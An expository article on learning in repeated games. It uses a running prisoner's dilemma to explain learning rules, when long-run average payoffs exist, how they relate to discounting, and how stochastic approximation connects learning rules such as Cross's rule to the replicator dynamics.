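# Long-run behaviour and average payoffs of learning agents in repeated games

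## Games, repeated play and learning rules

The theory of learning in games studies what happens when players play the same game many times and choose by reacting to experience, without first working out how perfectly rational opponents would play. Economists and mathematicians began it, and computer scientists now study much the same subject under the name of multi-agent learning. The players can be people, firms, animals or computer programs, and programs account for a good deal of the recent interest. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads already use algorithms to make their decisions. A program that resets a price every hour against rival programs is playing a repeated game.

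A single learner in a stable environment has a fairly easy task. A commuter choosing between two roads, whose choice does not affect the traffic, only has to try both often enough and then keep to the faster one. Two learners who face each other have a harder task, because each is part of what the other is trying to learn about. As Young (2016) writes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned".

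### The stage game

A stage game is the one-round game that the players repeat. It has a list of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a table that gives each player's numerical payoff for every combination of actions. All players choose at the same time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each either cooperate or defect. The running example uses the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) analysed this version in detail in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

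| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields a payoff of 4 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting therefore gains 1 in either case. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain can depend on the other player's action. With the common payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

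The even gap gives this game a simple payoff formula. A player's payoff in a round is 1, plus 3 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if the player itself cooperates. This holds in all four cells, so it also holds for averages over any number of rounds. A player who cooperates in a share x of the rounds, against an opponent who cooperates in a share y, earns an average of 1 + 3y − x per round, however their choices line up in time. In most games, one would also need to know how often each combination of choices occurred. Within a single round a player controls only its own choice, which changes its payoff by 1, but most of the difference between a good and a bad long run comes from the other player's choices, which change it by 3.

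A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is the average payoff over all combinations of the players' actions, weighted by how likely each combination is. If both players in the running prisoner's dilemma choose between their two actions by tossing a fair coin, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.

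A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone's strategy is a best response to everyone else's, so nobody gains by changing alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, finds the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma by holding one player's strategy fixed at a time. In the running example, if the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 from cooperating and 4 from defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defection gives the row player the higher payoff in both cases, and by symmetry the same is true for the column player, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each player then gets 1. Mutual cooperation would give each of them 3, but it is not an equilibrium because either player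 could gain 1 by defecting.

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 from the second if the faces match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have done better by switching. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each face with probability one half, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.

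Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every cell. A potential game has a single function of all players' actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches action. The prisoner's dilemma used as the running example is a potential game, with the number of defectors as one such function.

### Strategies and learning rules

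When players repeat the stage game, they can base their choices on what has happened so far. A strategy for the repeated game gives the probabilities of a player's next action after every possible history. The term is ambiguous, because "mixed strategy" is also the usual name for the probabilities in a single round. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, uses "strategy" only for the repeated game and "mixed actions" for the stage game, but most authors do not make this distinction.

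Players who plan ahead can do much better than mutual defection. One such plan, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for ever. A player who defects against it earns 4 instead of 3 in that round, then 1 instead of 3 in every later round, when both sides defect. If the player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, with δ below 1, cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1−δ) and defecting is worth 4 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 1/3 or more. Two such players who both use grim trigger are therefore in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and each earns 3 in every round.

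Many other outcomes are also equilibria. The folk theorem, a family of results, establishes in Young's summary that virtually any combination of payoffs can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets at least what it can guarantee by itself. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, that guarantee is 1. For patient players, equilibrium analysis alone therefore hardly narrows down what they will earn, but a theory of how they arrive at their behaviour might.

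A learning rule turns a player's past experience into probabilities for its next action. Because it maps histories to probabilities, it is formally a repeated-game strategy. It differs from a strategy such as grim trigger in how the player comes to use it. A player who adopts grim trigger has considered how the threat will affect the opponent's future choices. A learner who raises the probability of whichever action gave a high payoff last time does not consider such effects. It judges defection by the payoff in the current round, even if defecting will make the opponent stop cooperating in the next.

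*Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives the usual reason for studying such short-sighted players. In a large population whose members meet at random, a player is unlikely to meet the same opponent again for a long time, and so has little reason to give up payoff now in order to influence that opponent. This argument is much weaker for two rival firms, or two pricing programs, that face each other every day, and much of the theory concerns such fixed pairs.

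Fudenberg and Levine accept that some player's learning rule will usually not be the best reply to the other rules in use. They ask only that there be no fairly obvious and simple improvement on it. They reject the alternative of supposing that players choose their rules in advance, each knowing the others' rules, and that these choices form an equilibrium of some larger game, because that would assume an equilibrium in order to explain one.

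How much a player can gain by abandoning a learning rule that everyone else follows is still an open question. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, examine rules that lead players to the outcome with the largest total payoff if everyone follows them. In their prisoner's dilemma example, that outcome is mutual cooperation, but a player following the rule they study ends up defecting against an opponent who cooperates in every round. They also prove that for every rule of this kind that relies only on a player's own actions and payoffs, there is a game in which some player does better by switching to a different rule.

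A learner can choose among whole plans, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, as well as among single actions. In experiments, many people learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which most reinforcement models in experimental game theory had failed to predict. Izquierdo and colleagues report Ido Erev and Alvin Roth's 2001 explanation that those models let players learn only which immediate action to take, cooperate or defect.

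### What a learner observes

Learning rules differ in the information they use after each round. Suppose you cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma from the running example, the other player defects, and you receive 0.

If you observe only your own payoffs, you learn just that cooperating gave you 0 this time. You do not know what defecting would have given you, and you may not even know that there is another player. Shah and Marden, like Talebi, call rules that work from this information alone completely uncoupled. Computer scientists call this kind of information bandit feedback, after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

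A second possibility is that you also observe the payoffs your other actions would have given you. For example, you see that cooperating gave you a payoff of 0 and that defecting would have given you 1. In the basic model in Hartline's review, a learner chooses an action, observes the payoffs of all actions, and receives the payoff of the chosen one. A driver learns this way by checking afterwards how long the other road took.

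Finally, you may observe the other player's action. From that and your own payoff table, you can work out the payoff you would have received by defecting, and also keep a record of how the opponent tends to play. A rule is uncoupled if it uses the history of everyone's actions and the player's own payoff table, but not the other players' payoffs. This restriction is natural because players seldom know exactly what their rivals want.

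These differences concern the information a rule uses, which may be less than the player could work out. All four payoffs in the running example are different, so a player who knows the table can infer the opponent's action from its own payoff. A payoff of 4 or 3 means that the opponent cooperated, and 1 or 0 means that it defected. Many rules don't use this information. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes independent learners, who ignore one another and treat the effect of other players as noise, from joint-action learners, who observe the others' actions and estimate their strategies. Independent learning takes little computation however many players there are, but it loses the guarantees that the same algorithm has when it learns alone, because those guarantees assume an environment that does not change. The computation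 needed for joint-action learning grows exponentially with the number of players.

Five families of rules have drawn most of the study:

- With accumulated reinforcement, a player keeps a running total of what each action has earned and plays the actions with larger totals more often.
- With regret minimisation, a player compares its earnings with those of the best single action in hindsight and adjusts its play so that the shortfall per round vanishes.
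- In fictitious play, a player assumes that the opponent will go on choosing actions in the proportions seen so far, and plays a best response to those proportions.
- In aspiration learning, a player becomes more likely to repeat an action whose payoff reached a satisfactory level, and less likely to repeat one whose payoff fell short.
- In Q-learning, a player keeps an estimate of the value of each action, moves it part of the way towards each new result, and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate.

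Players can use accumulated reinforcement, aspiration learning and Q-learning when they observe only their own payoffs. Fictitious play requires them to observe the opponent's actions. Standard regret minimisation requires the payoffs of every action, though some versions use only the payoffs they receive.

### Why the theory asks about the long run

The first rounds of any learning process are weak evidence about the rule, because they depend on a few random draws and on starting probabilities or beliefs, which the modeller has to pick. Theorists therefore study the limit as the number of rounds grows, to find which of these early differences fade and which kinds of behaviour survive. Sometimes the starting point has a permanent effect because play locks into one of several possible outcomes, and theorists then try to find those outcomes and the probability of each.

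Researchers initially hoped that learning would lead players to equilibria, which would explain why anyone should expect a Nash equilibrium. This hope has partly held up. Hart (2005), in *Adaptive Heuristics*, presents a large class of simple rules that generate rational behaviour in the long run, though play is rational only when judged over many rounds, not in each round separately. From round to round, play can vary widely, and Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, list convergence, cycling and even chaos among the known outcomes. They also recall one reason why mixed equilibria are hard to learn. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, a player earns the same on average from heads, tails or any mixture of the two, so its own payoff gives it no reason to choose the one mixture that keeps the opponent indifferent.

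Recent work has asked different questions about long-run play. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) targets cycles to which play returns after a small disturbance. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) study learners whose information always remains noisy. Play does not converge in general, so they ask which actions occur more often in the long run, and by how much.

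The main reservation about this approach is that agents may take a long time to reach their limiting behaviour. Izquierdo and colleagues found that fast learners in their model reach their final behaviour quickly, while slow learners first pass through two distinct temporary regimes. Someone who watched only the first few thousand rounds could easily mistake a temporary regime for the final one.

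The long-run outcome of a repeated game can be described by where play goes and by what the players receive, usually measured as the average payoff, the total received so far divided by the number of rounds. Young distinguishes rules under which the players' behaviour converges to an equilibrium from rules under which only their payoffs do. Knowing about one can mislead about the other. Fudenberg and Levine give an example, due to Fudenberg and David Kreps, in which two players receive 1 each if they choose different actions, A and B, and 0 each if they choose the same one. Both use fictitious play, and both start with the same slight belief that the other will choose B, so both choose A. Each then leans towards expecting A, so both choose B, and they keep switching together for ever. Over time each player chooses each action half the time, matching the proportions in the game's mixed Nash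 equilibrium. That equilibrium gives each player an average of one half per round, but these players receive 0 in every round.

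## What a long-run average payoff is and when it exists

Players' payoffs can depend on which actions they play in the same round, as they did for the fictitious-play pair, so calculating an average payoff starts with counting how many times they play each combination of actions.

Write u(a) for a player's payoff when the players choose the combination a, and a₁, a₂, … for the combinations they choose in rounds 1, 2 and so on. The average payoff up to round T is

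(1/T) × [u(a₁) + u(a₂) + … + u(a_T)].

The order of the terms does not affect the sum, so we can group rounds with the same combination. If the combination a occurred in a share f(a) of the first T rounds, the average payoff is the sum of f(a) × u(a) over all combinations. The shares f(a) are the joint frequency of play. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (Ostrovski and van Strien, 2013) uses the same identity in continuous time, with shares of time in place of shares of rounds.

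Suppose that in ten rounds of the running prisoner's dilemma both players cooperate four times, both defect three times, the row player alone defects twice and the column player alone defects once. The row player's total is 4×3 + 3×1 + 2×4 + 1×0 = 23, an average of 2.3. The column player's total is 12 + 3 + 0 + 4 = 19, an average of 1.9.

### The feasible set

The shares cannot be negative and they add up to 1, so the pair of average payoffs is a weighted average of the payoff pairs in the table. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of those pairs, which game theorists call the feasible set. This set includes its boundary, so if the average payoffs converge, their limit is also in the set.

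In the running game the feasible set is a rhombus with corners (3, 3), (4, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 4). A player can average 4 only if the other averages 0. If one averages 3.5, the other can average at most 1.5. The sum of the two averages is always between 2 and 6, and only constant mutual cooperation reaches 6.

Players can also achieve every point in the feasible set as a long-run average payoff. *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1992) proves this by approximating the desired point with fractions and having the players repeat a fixed cycle of action combinations in those proportions. In this prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate in three rounds out of four and both defect in the fourth average 2.5 each. For a point that no finite cycle hits exactly, the players move through a series of cycles that approximate it more and more closely. The folk theorem describes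 which of these points patient, forward-looking players could sustain in equilibrium.

### Average payoff and average behaviour

In one coordination game, two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If they play (A, A) in odd rounds and (B, B) in even rounds, they always match and average 1. If they instead toss separate fair coins to choose, in the long run they match in half the rounds and average 1/2. Each player chooses A half the time in both cases.

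The separate frequencies are the same in both cases, but the joint frequencies differ. The alternating players spend half their rounds in each of the two matching cells, while the coin-tossers spend a quarter in each of the four. Under any pair of mixed strategies, as with the coin-tossers, the share of each cell is the product of two separate shares. Nash equilibrium assumes this independence, as Hartline notes, while correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept, allows any joint distribution. Ostrovski and van Strien likewise treat the pairs of mixed strategies as only part of the space of joint distributions.

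Repetition can therefore give players payoffs that independent mixing in a single round cannot. Consider a version of the coordination game in which matching on A pays 2 to the first player and 1 to the second, and matching on B pays 1 and 2. Players who alternate between the two matches average 1.5 each. If they mix independently and have equal expected payoffs, neither can get more than 0.75.

The prisoner's dilemma used as the running example is an exception, because its payoff formula 1 + 3y − x depends only on the two players' separate rates of cooperation. This is not true of the common version with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In that version, two players who each cooperate in half the rounds average 2.5 if they take turns defecting, 2.25 if they each toss a coin, and 2 if they always choose the same action.

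Other fictitious-play pairs can fail like the one that earned 0. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) reports that fictitious play is prone to miscoordination when it plays against itself, particularly in games that reward players for choosing different actions.

### Averages that never settle

The average payoff over the first T rounds exists for every T, but it may not have a limit as T grows. Suppose a player receives 1 in rounds 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, 64 to 127, and so on, and 0 in all others. The rounds with payoff 1 run from 4ᵏ up to but not including 2·4ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

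| Up to round | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 5 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 85 | 85 |
| Average payoff | 0.714 | 0.333 | 0.677 | 0.333 | 0.669 | 0.333 |

The average is exactly 1/3 just before each paying block begins and close to 2/3 when the block ends. It keeps swinging between these levels forever because each new block is long compared with everything before it. If the blocks had a fixed length, each one would affect the average less as the number of rounds grew, and the average would converge.

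The lower limit of an average is the lowest value it keeps coming arbitrarily close to, no matter how many rounds have passed, and the upper limit is the highest such value. The average has a limit exactly when the two are equal. Here they are 1/3 and 2/3, so it has none. If both players in the running game cooperated in the paying blocks and defected in all other rounds, each player's average payoff would have a lower limit of 5/3 and an upper limit of 7/3.

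Learning models can produce this pattern without anyone designing it. In the replicator dynamics, where an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the current average, a path may approach a cycle of rest points and stay longer at each one than at the one before. *Stable and Historic Behavior in Replicator Equations Generated by Similar-Order Preserving Mappings* (2022) describes stays that grow exponentially, separated by fast transitions, and calls the resulting failure of time averages to converge "historic behavior". *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) shows that the average composition of the population in a three-strategy evolutionary game ends up circling the edge of a triangle. The frequencies in fictitious play can also cycle for ever, as in a game devised by Lloyd Shapley, and even players who minimise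 regret can have averages that never converge.

In the three-strategy game, time averages fail to converge from every interior starting point except the equilibrium itself. This is consistent with a general theorem, recalled in the 2022 paper, that every invariant distribution (one that the dynamics leave unchanged) gives probability zero to the starting points whose time averages fail to converge. The invariant distributions in this game put all their weight on the rest points and none on the paths that nearly every population would take.

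Average payoffs can converge even when the frequencies of play do not. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2023) analyses an evolutionary trust game where this happens. It can also happen in the running game. Suppose two players alternate between (cooperate, cooperate) and (defect, defect) for a long block, then take turns defecting for a much longer block, and keep switching between these two patterns, with each block longer than the last by the same factor. The joint frequencies never settle, but both players' average payoffs converge to 2.

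Average payoffs converge when each player chooses with fixed probabilities that depend only on the outcome of the previous round. The outcomes then form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one, with the four cells of the payoff table as its states. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, compute average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma from the invariant distribution of this chain. The first round can affect the long-run average only if the chain has more than one invariant distribution.

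Two tit-for-tat players in the running game show the difference. If both start by cooperating, they average 3. If both start by defecting, they average 1. If one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, they take turns defecting and average 2. If each player instead makes the wrong move with some small probability in every round, the chain has a single invariant distribution, in which each player cooperates half the time. Both then average 2 from every starting point, however small that probability is.

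### Averages and discounting

A discounted payoff gives less weight to later rounds. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, its normalised form is

(1 − δ) × [u(a₁) + δu(a₂) + δ²u(a₃) + …].

The factor 1 − δ puts the discounted sum on the same scale as the stage-game payoffs, so a constant payoff of 3 has a discounted value of 3.

The discounted payoff is itself a weighted average of the undiscounted averages. If U₁, U₂, U₃, … are the average payoffs up to rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on, rearranging the sum gives

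(1 − δ)² × [U₁ + 2δU₂ + 3δ²U₃ + …],

and the weights in front of the U's add up to 1. As δ approaches 1, the weight on any fixed early round vanishes and only late averages count. The discounted payoff therefore cannot stray outside the range in which the late averages move. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, state the result as a chain of inequalities. The lower limit of the average is at most the lower limit of the discounted payoff, which is at most its upper limit, which is at most the upper limit of the average.

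It follows that if the average converges, the discounted payoff converges to the same number. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, trace this result to Georg Frobenius, who published it in 1880. The converse fails for some unbounded sequences, but a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood establishes it for every sequence that is bounded above or below. Payoffs in a finite stage game are bounded, so their average converges exactly when the discounted payoff does.

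When neither the average nor the discounted payoff converges, the two can behave quite differently. For the payoffs in blocks from 4ᵏ to 2·4ᵏ, the average swings between 1/3 and 2/3, whereas the discounted payoff moves only between about 0.497 and 0.503 as δ approaches 1. Bishop and colleagues construct a sequence whose average ranges from 1/2 to 1 and whose discounted value ranges from 3/4 to 1. They also construct one with blocks of length 1!, 2!, 3! and so on, for which both range over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

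All of this concerns a fixed sequence of payoffs, so it applies directly to learners whose rules do not depend on δ. Players who plan ahead may change their behaviour as δ changes. For example, two grim-trigger players in the running game have reason to cooperate only if δ is at least 1/3. *On Uniform Tauberian Theorems for Dynamic Games* (Khlopin, 2014) proves a version for the values of games in which players optimise, but it requires the values to converge at the same pace from all starting states (uniform convergence).

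### One run and the average over many runs

Most learning rules involve chance, so the same rules can produce a different history each time. The realised average is a player's average payoff per round in one run. The expected average up to round T is the mean of the realised averages over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose two learners in the running game eventually lock into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, each with probability 1/2. Their expected average payoff converges to 2, but the average in each run approaches either 3 or 1. If both players instead choose their actions by tossing a coin in every round, the expected average is also 2, and the average in almost every run approaches 2. The expected average alone does not distinguish these two cases.

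Lock-in of this kind occurs in signalling games, a well-studied model of communication. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both succeed if the act fits the state. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) prove in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that with reinforcement learners the expected payoff converges with probability 1, but that chance determines which system of signals emerges. Two states may end up sharing a signal while another state has two signals of its own. With three equally likely states, that system succeeds two thirds of the time, while a system with one signal per state always succeeds. Each has a positive probability of emerging.

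If the average converges in every run, the expected value of the limit equals the limit of the expected averages, because payoffs are bounded. Without convergence, the order of taking limits and expectations matters, as Sorin points out. For example, suppose a player's payoffs depend on a single toss of a fair coin. After heads, the player receives 1 in the rounds from 4ᵏ to 2·4ᵏ and 0 in all others. After tails, the 1s and 0s are swapped. The expected average is 1/2 at every T, so its limit is 1/2, although the average in both runs swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Taking the lower limit in each run first and then the expectation gives 1/3.

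Authors therefore have to say which quantity they mean. In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, Schipper (2015) uses the lower limit of the expected averages, which always exists and is 1/2 in this example.

### The case for the undiscounted average, and against it

Economists who study repeated games mostly discount payoffs. Theorists who compare learning rules more often use the undiscounted average because, as Schipper explains, they want to know what a rule achieves once it has had a fair chance to learn. Schipper conjectures that the paper's results would also hold with discounting if players were patient enough.

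The undiscounted average also avoids depending on details the players may not know. Sorin observes that an analysis with discounting needs the precise discount factor, while in a game of known finite length the last round affects everything before it. In the running prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, the only Nash equilibrium payoff is 1 each, however long the game. Cavounidis and colleagues accept the complaint about discount factors but think that giving up impatience altogether goes too far. They instead require each strategy to remain optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor.

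The more serious objection for learning is the time it takes to reach the limit. A rule that earns 1 per round for a million rounds and 3 per round after that has a long-run average of 3, but its average is only 2 after two million rounds and 2.8 after ten million. Many people who use a learning rule will have stopped long before then. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, judge rules by average reward but want a rule to do three things quickly: approach the best-response payoff against a chosen class of opponents, get at least what it can guarantee by itself against all others, and come close to the optimum against a copy of itself.

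Another remedy is to add up the losses without dividing by the number of rounds. If a learner falls short of the best attainable payoff by 1/√t in round t, its average shortfall goes to zero, but its total shortfall after T rounds is about 2√T and grows without bound. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) studies players who experiment with actions of unknown payoff and evaluates them by their accumulated shortfall relative to full information. This "strong long-run average criterion" can separate rules that have the same limiting average. Unless the players also receive background information, however, the accumulated shortfall is generally infinite and the criterion can't rank the rules.

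Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, show how much the path of play can matter even when its limit is certain. Two firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging a high price. Each firm delegates pricing to an algorithm and chooses only its learning rate. The algorithm changes the probability of the high price in whichever direction raises the firm's current profit. Both algorithms always end up at the low price, so the long-run average is the same for every pair of learning rates, but the firms care about discounted profit along the way.

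Whether a firm wants a fast algorithm depends on how the gain from undercutting varies with the rival's price. If the gain is larger against a low-price rival than against a high-price one, a firm that cuts its price quickly also makes its rival's algorithm cut faster, so it may do better by learning more slowly. In an example with payoffs of 9, 8, −1 and −3, where both firms start with a 0.9 probability of the high price and the rival's learning rate is 1, the best learning rate is about 0.91. Under some such payoffs and starting points, both firms choose moderate rates in equilibrium. If the gain is at least as large against a high-price rival, each firm always prefers to learn faster.

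The running game, where defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does, belongs to the second type. Suppose both players again start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating, and future payoffs are discounted continuously at rate 1. If both have a learning rate of 1, each gets a normalised discounted payoff of about 1.97. If one player learns almost instantly and the other keeps a rate of 1, the fast learner gets about 2.45 and the slow one about 0.52. If both learn almost instantly, each gets about 1. Choosing a learning speed is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma, though the long-run average payoff is 1 in every case.

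## How a random learning rule is turned into a differential equation

The two pricing algorithms adjust their probabilities smoothly, so their starting probabilities determine their whole path. Under most learning rules, the probabilities change more randomly, depending on which actions the players happen to draw. The standard way to predict the long run is to replace each random change with its average. This gives a differential equation, called the mean-field equation of the rule, which is usually much easier to analyse than the random process. It is harder to establish how closely the random process must follow this equation.

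### Cross's rule and the replicator dynamics

The simplest example is a rule named after the economist John Cross, who proposed it in 1973. It requires payoffs between 0 and 1. After receiving a payoff u, a player moves the probability of the action it just played towards 1 by a fraction γu of the remaining distance, where γ is the step size. The player shrinks every other probability by the same fraction, so the probabilities still add to 1. A payoff of 0 changes nothing, and no payoff makes the chosen action less likely.

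Leslie (2004) notes in *Reinforcement learning in games* that any game with bounded payoffs can be rescaled so that its payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Dividing the payoffs of the running prisoner's dilemma by 4 gives 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Suppose each player cooperates with probability 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. The four outcomes are then equally likely.

| Outcome | Row player's rescaled payoff | Row player's new probability of cooperating |
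|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.75 | 0.5375 |
| Only the row player cooperates | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the column player cooperates | 1 | 0.45 |
| Both defect | 0.25 | 0.4875 |

The average of the new probabilities is 0.49375, so the expected change is −0.00625. Cooperation declines because the player gets larger rewards when they happen to defect, not because bad results discourage them from cooperating.

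The general calculation is short. Write xⱼ for the probability of action j, uⱼ for its expected payoff against the opponent's current mixed strategy, and ū for the player's overall expected payoff, the sum of xₖuₖ over all actions k. With probability xⱼ the player chooses j, and xⱼ then rises by γuⱼ(1 − xⱼ) on average. With probability xₖ it chooses some other action k, and xⱼ falls by γuₖxⱼ on average. The expected change in xⱼ is therefore

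γ × [xⱼuⱼ(1 − xⱼ) − xⱼ × (sum of xₖuₖ over all k other than j)]

= γxⱼ × [uⱼ − xⱼuⱼ − (sum of xₖuₖ over all k other than j)]

= γxⱼ × (uⱼ − ū).

The last line follows because the two subtracted terms add up to ū. Nothing in the calculation is an approximation. If one round counts as γ units of time, the expected motion per unit of time is

dxⱼ/dt = xⱼ(uⱼ − ū),

which is the replicator dynamics. Biologists use this equation for a population in which types with above-average reproductive success become more common. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this kind converges to it in a continuous-time limit, and so gave the equation a meaning that has nothing to do with biology. Here the "population" is one player's set of probabilities.

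In the running game, cooperating always earns 0.25 less than defecting after rescaling. If x is the row player's probability of cooperating, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x)/4, and the column player's probability follows the same equation. The odds of cooperating, x/(1 − x), shrink by a factor of e, about 2.72, every four units of time. If both probabilities start strictly between 0 and 1, they approach 0, and each player's expected payoff approaches 1 in the original units.

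Exponential learning leads to the same equation. A player adds up the payoffs of each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these totals. The logarithm of xⱼ is then the total for j minus a term that all actions share, so differentiating it gives the same rate of change, xⱼ(uⱼ − ū). Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, explain how a player who sees only its own payoffs can still use this rule. The player divides each payoff by the probability of choosing the action that earned it, then adds the result to that action's total. Rarely chosen actions therefore get larger additions when they are chosen, which makes the payoff estimates correct on average.

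### Shrinking steps and a new clock

All these rules have a common form:

next state = state + step size × (expected motion + noise).

For Cross's rule, the state is the list of all players' probabilities. The expected change in the state depends only on the current state. The noise is the difference between the actual change in a round and the expected change, and its expected value is zero whatever the history. Mathematicians call such a process a stochastic approximation, and Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro began its study in 1951.

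The noise in a single round is much larger than the expected motion. In the table above, the expected motion of x is −0.0625 before multiplication by the step size, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.31. Over many rounds, however, the expected motion adds up in much the same direction and the noise largely cancels.

How completely the noise cancels depends on the step sizes. If they shrink like 1/n, where n is the round number, their sum still grows without bound, so the process can travel any distance. But the sum of their squares is finite, so the noise added after round n has a total variance of at most about 1/n times the variance in one round. After round 10,000, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of at most about one hundredth of that in a single round.

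The same number of rounds now represents much less learning later in the process, so theorists measure time by the sum of the step sizes instead of the number of rounds. With steps of 1/n, the time at round n is roughly the natural logarithm of n, so one unit of time runs from round 1,000 to about round 2,700, or from round 1,000,000 to about round 2,700,000. Later units contain more steps, each of them smaller, so the variance of the total noise within a unit goes to zero.

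The step-size schedule also affects how fast behaviour changes. Leslie's experiments use step sizes of 1/(n + 100)^ρ, with ρ above 0.5 and at most 1. In the running example, with ρ = 1 and an even start, a million rounds amount to about 9.2 units of clock time, and the equation predicts that each player still cooperates with probability 0.09. With ρ = 0.8, they amount to about 67 units, and the predicted probability is below one in ten million.

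Average payoffs are taken over rounds, not clock time. With steps of 1/n, the most recent unit of clock time contains about 63% of the rounds so far. If play converges, this makes no difference, because the average payoff converges to the expected payoff at the limit. If the solution of the equation keeps cycling, the average payoff depends mainly on the latest part of the cycle and can keep rising and falling as the cycle continues.

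### The limit-set theorem

On the new clock, we join the successive states by straight lines to form a path that we can compare with the equation. For each time t, we start an exact solution of the equation at the path's position and measure the largest gap between the two over the next T units of time. The path is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory if, for every fixed T, this gap goes to zero as t grows. The path need not stay close to any single solution forever, because small errors can accumulate.

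What such a path can do in the long run is the subject of the limit-set theorem, which Michel Benaïm proved and developed further with Morris Hirsch. Benaïm (1999), in *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*, is the standard reference. The theorem requires that:

- the expected motion changes smoothly enough with the state for the equation to have exactly one solution from each starting point;
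- the states stay within a bounded region;
- the step sizes go to zero, but their sum is infinite;
- the noise has expected value zero given the history, apart from any bias that vanishes over time;
- either the variance of the noise is bounded and the squared step sizes have a finite sum, or the noise itself is bounded and the step sizes shrink faster than 1/log n.

Then, with probability 1, the limit set of the random process is internally chain transitive for the mean-field equation. Cross's rule meets the first two conditions because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the replicator dynamics are a polynomial in them. Its noise is bounded, so even steps of 1/√n are small enough, although their squares have an infinite sum. Leslie applies the theorem to Cross's rule with shrinking steps.

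A set is internally chain transitive if it is closed and bounded and one can get from any point in it to any other by following solutions of the differential equation within the set, with finitely many small jumps between them. This must be possible however small the jumps are required to be and however long each solution must be followed before the next jump.

```
x ~~~~~~~~~~~~> o
                :  tiny jump
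                o ~~~~~~~~~~~~> o
                                :  tiny jump
                                o ~~~~~~~~~~~~> y
```

Each wavy arrow is a segment of an exact solution. A single rest point and a closed cycle are both internally chain transitive, but the interval from x = 0 to x = 1 in the running game is not. Solutions that start near 1 move down to 0, and after a tiny jump away from 0 they move back to 0, so there is no way to return to 1.

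When both players learn, the only internally chain transitive sets in that game are the four corners of the square of cooperation probabilities. The theorem therefore guarantees that two Cross learners with suitable shrinking steps settle on one of the four pure outcomes, though it does not by itself determine which one. Their long-run average payoffs are then 1 each, 3 each, or 4 for one player and 0 for the other.

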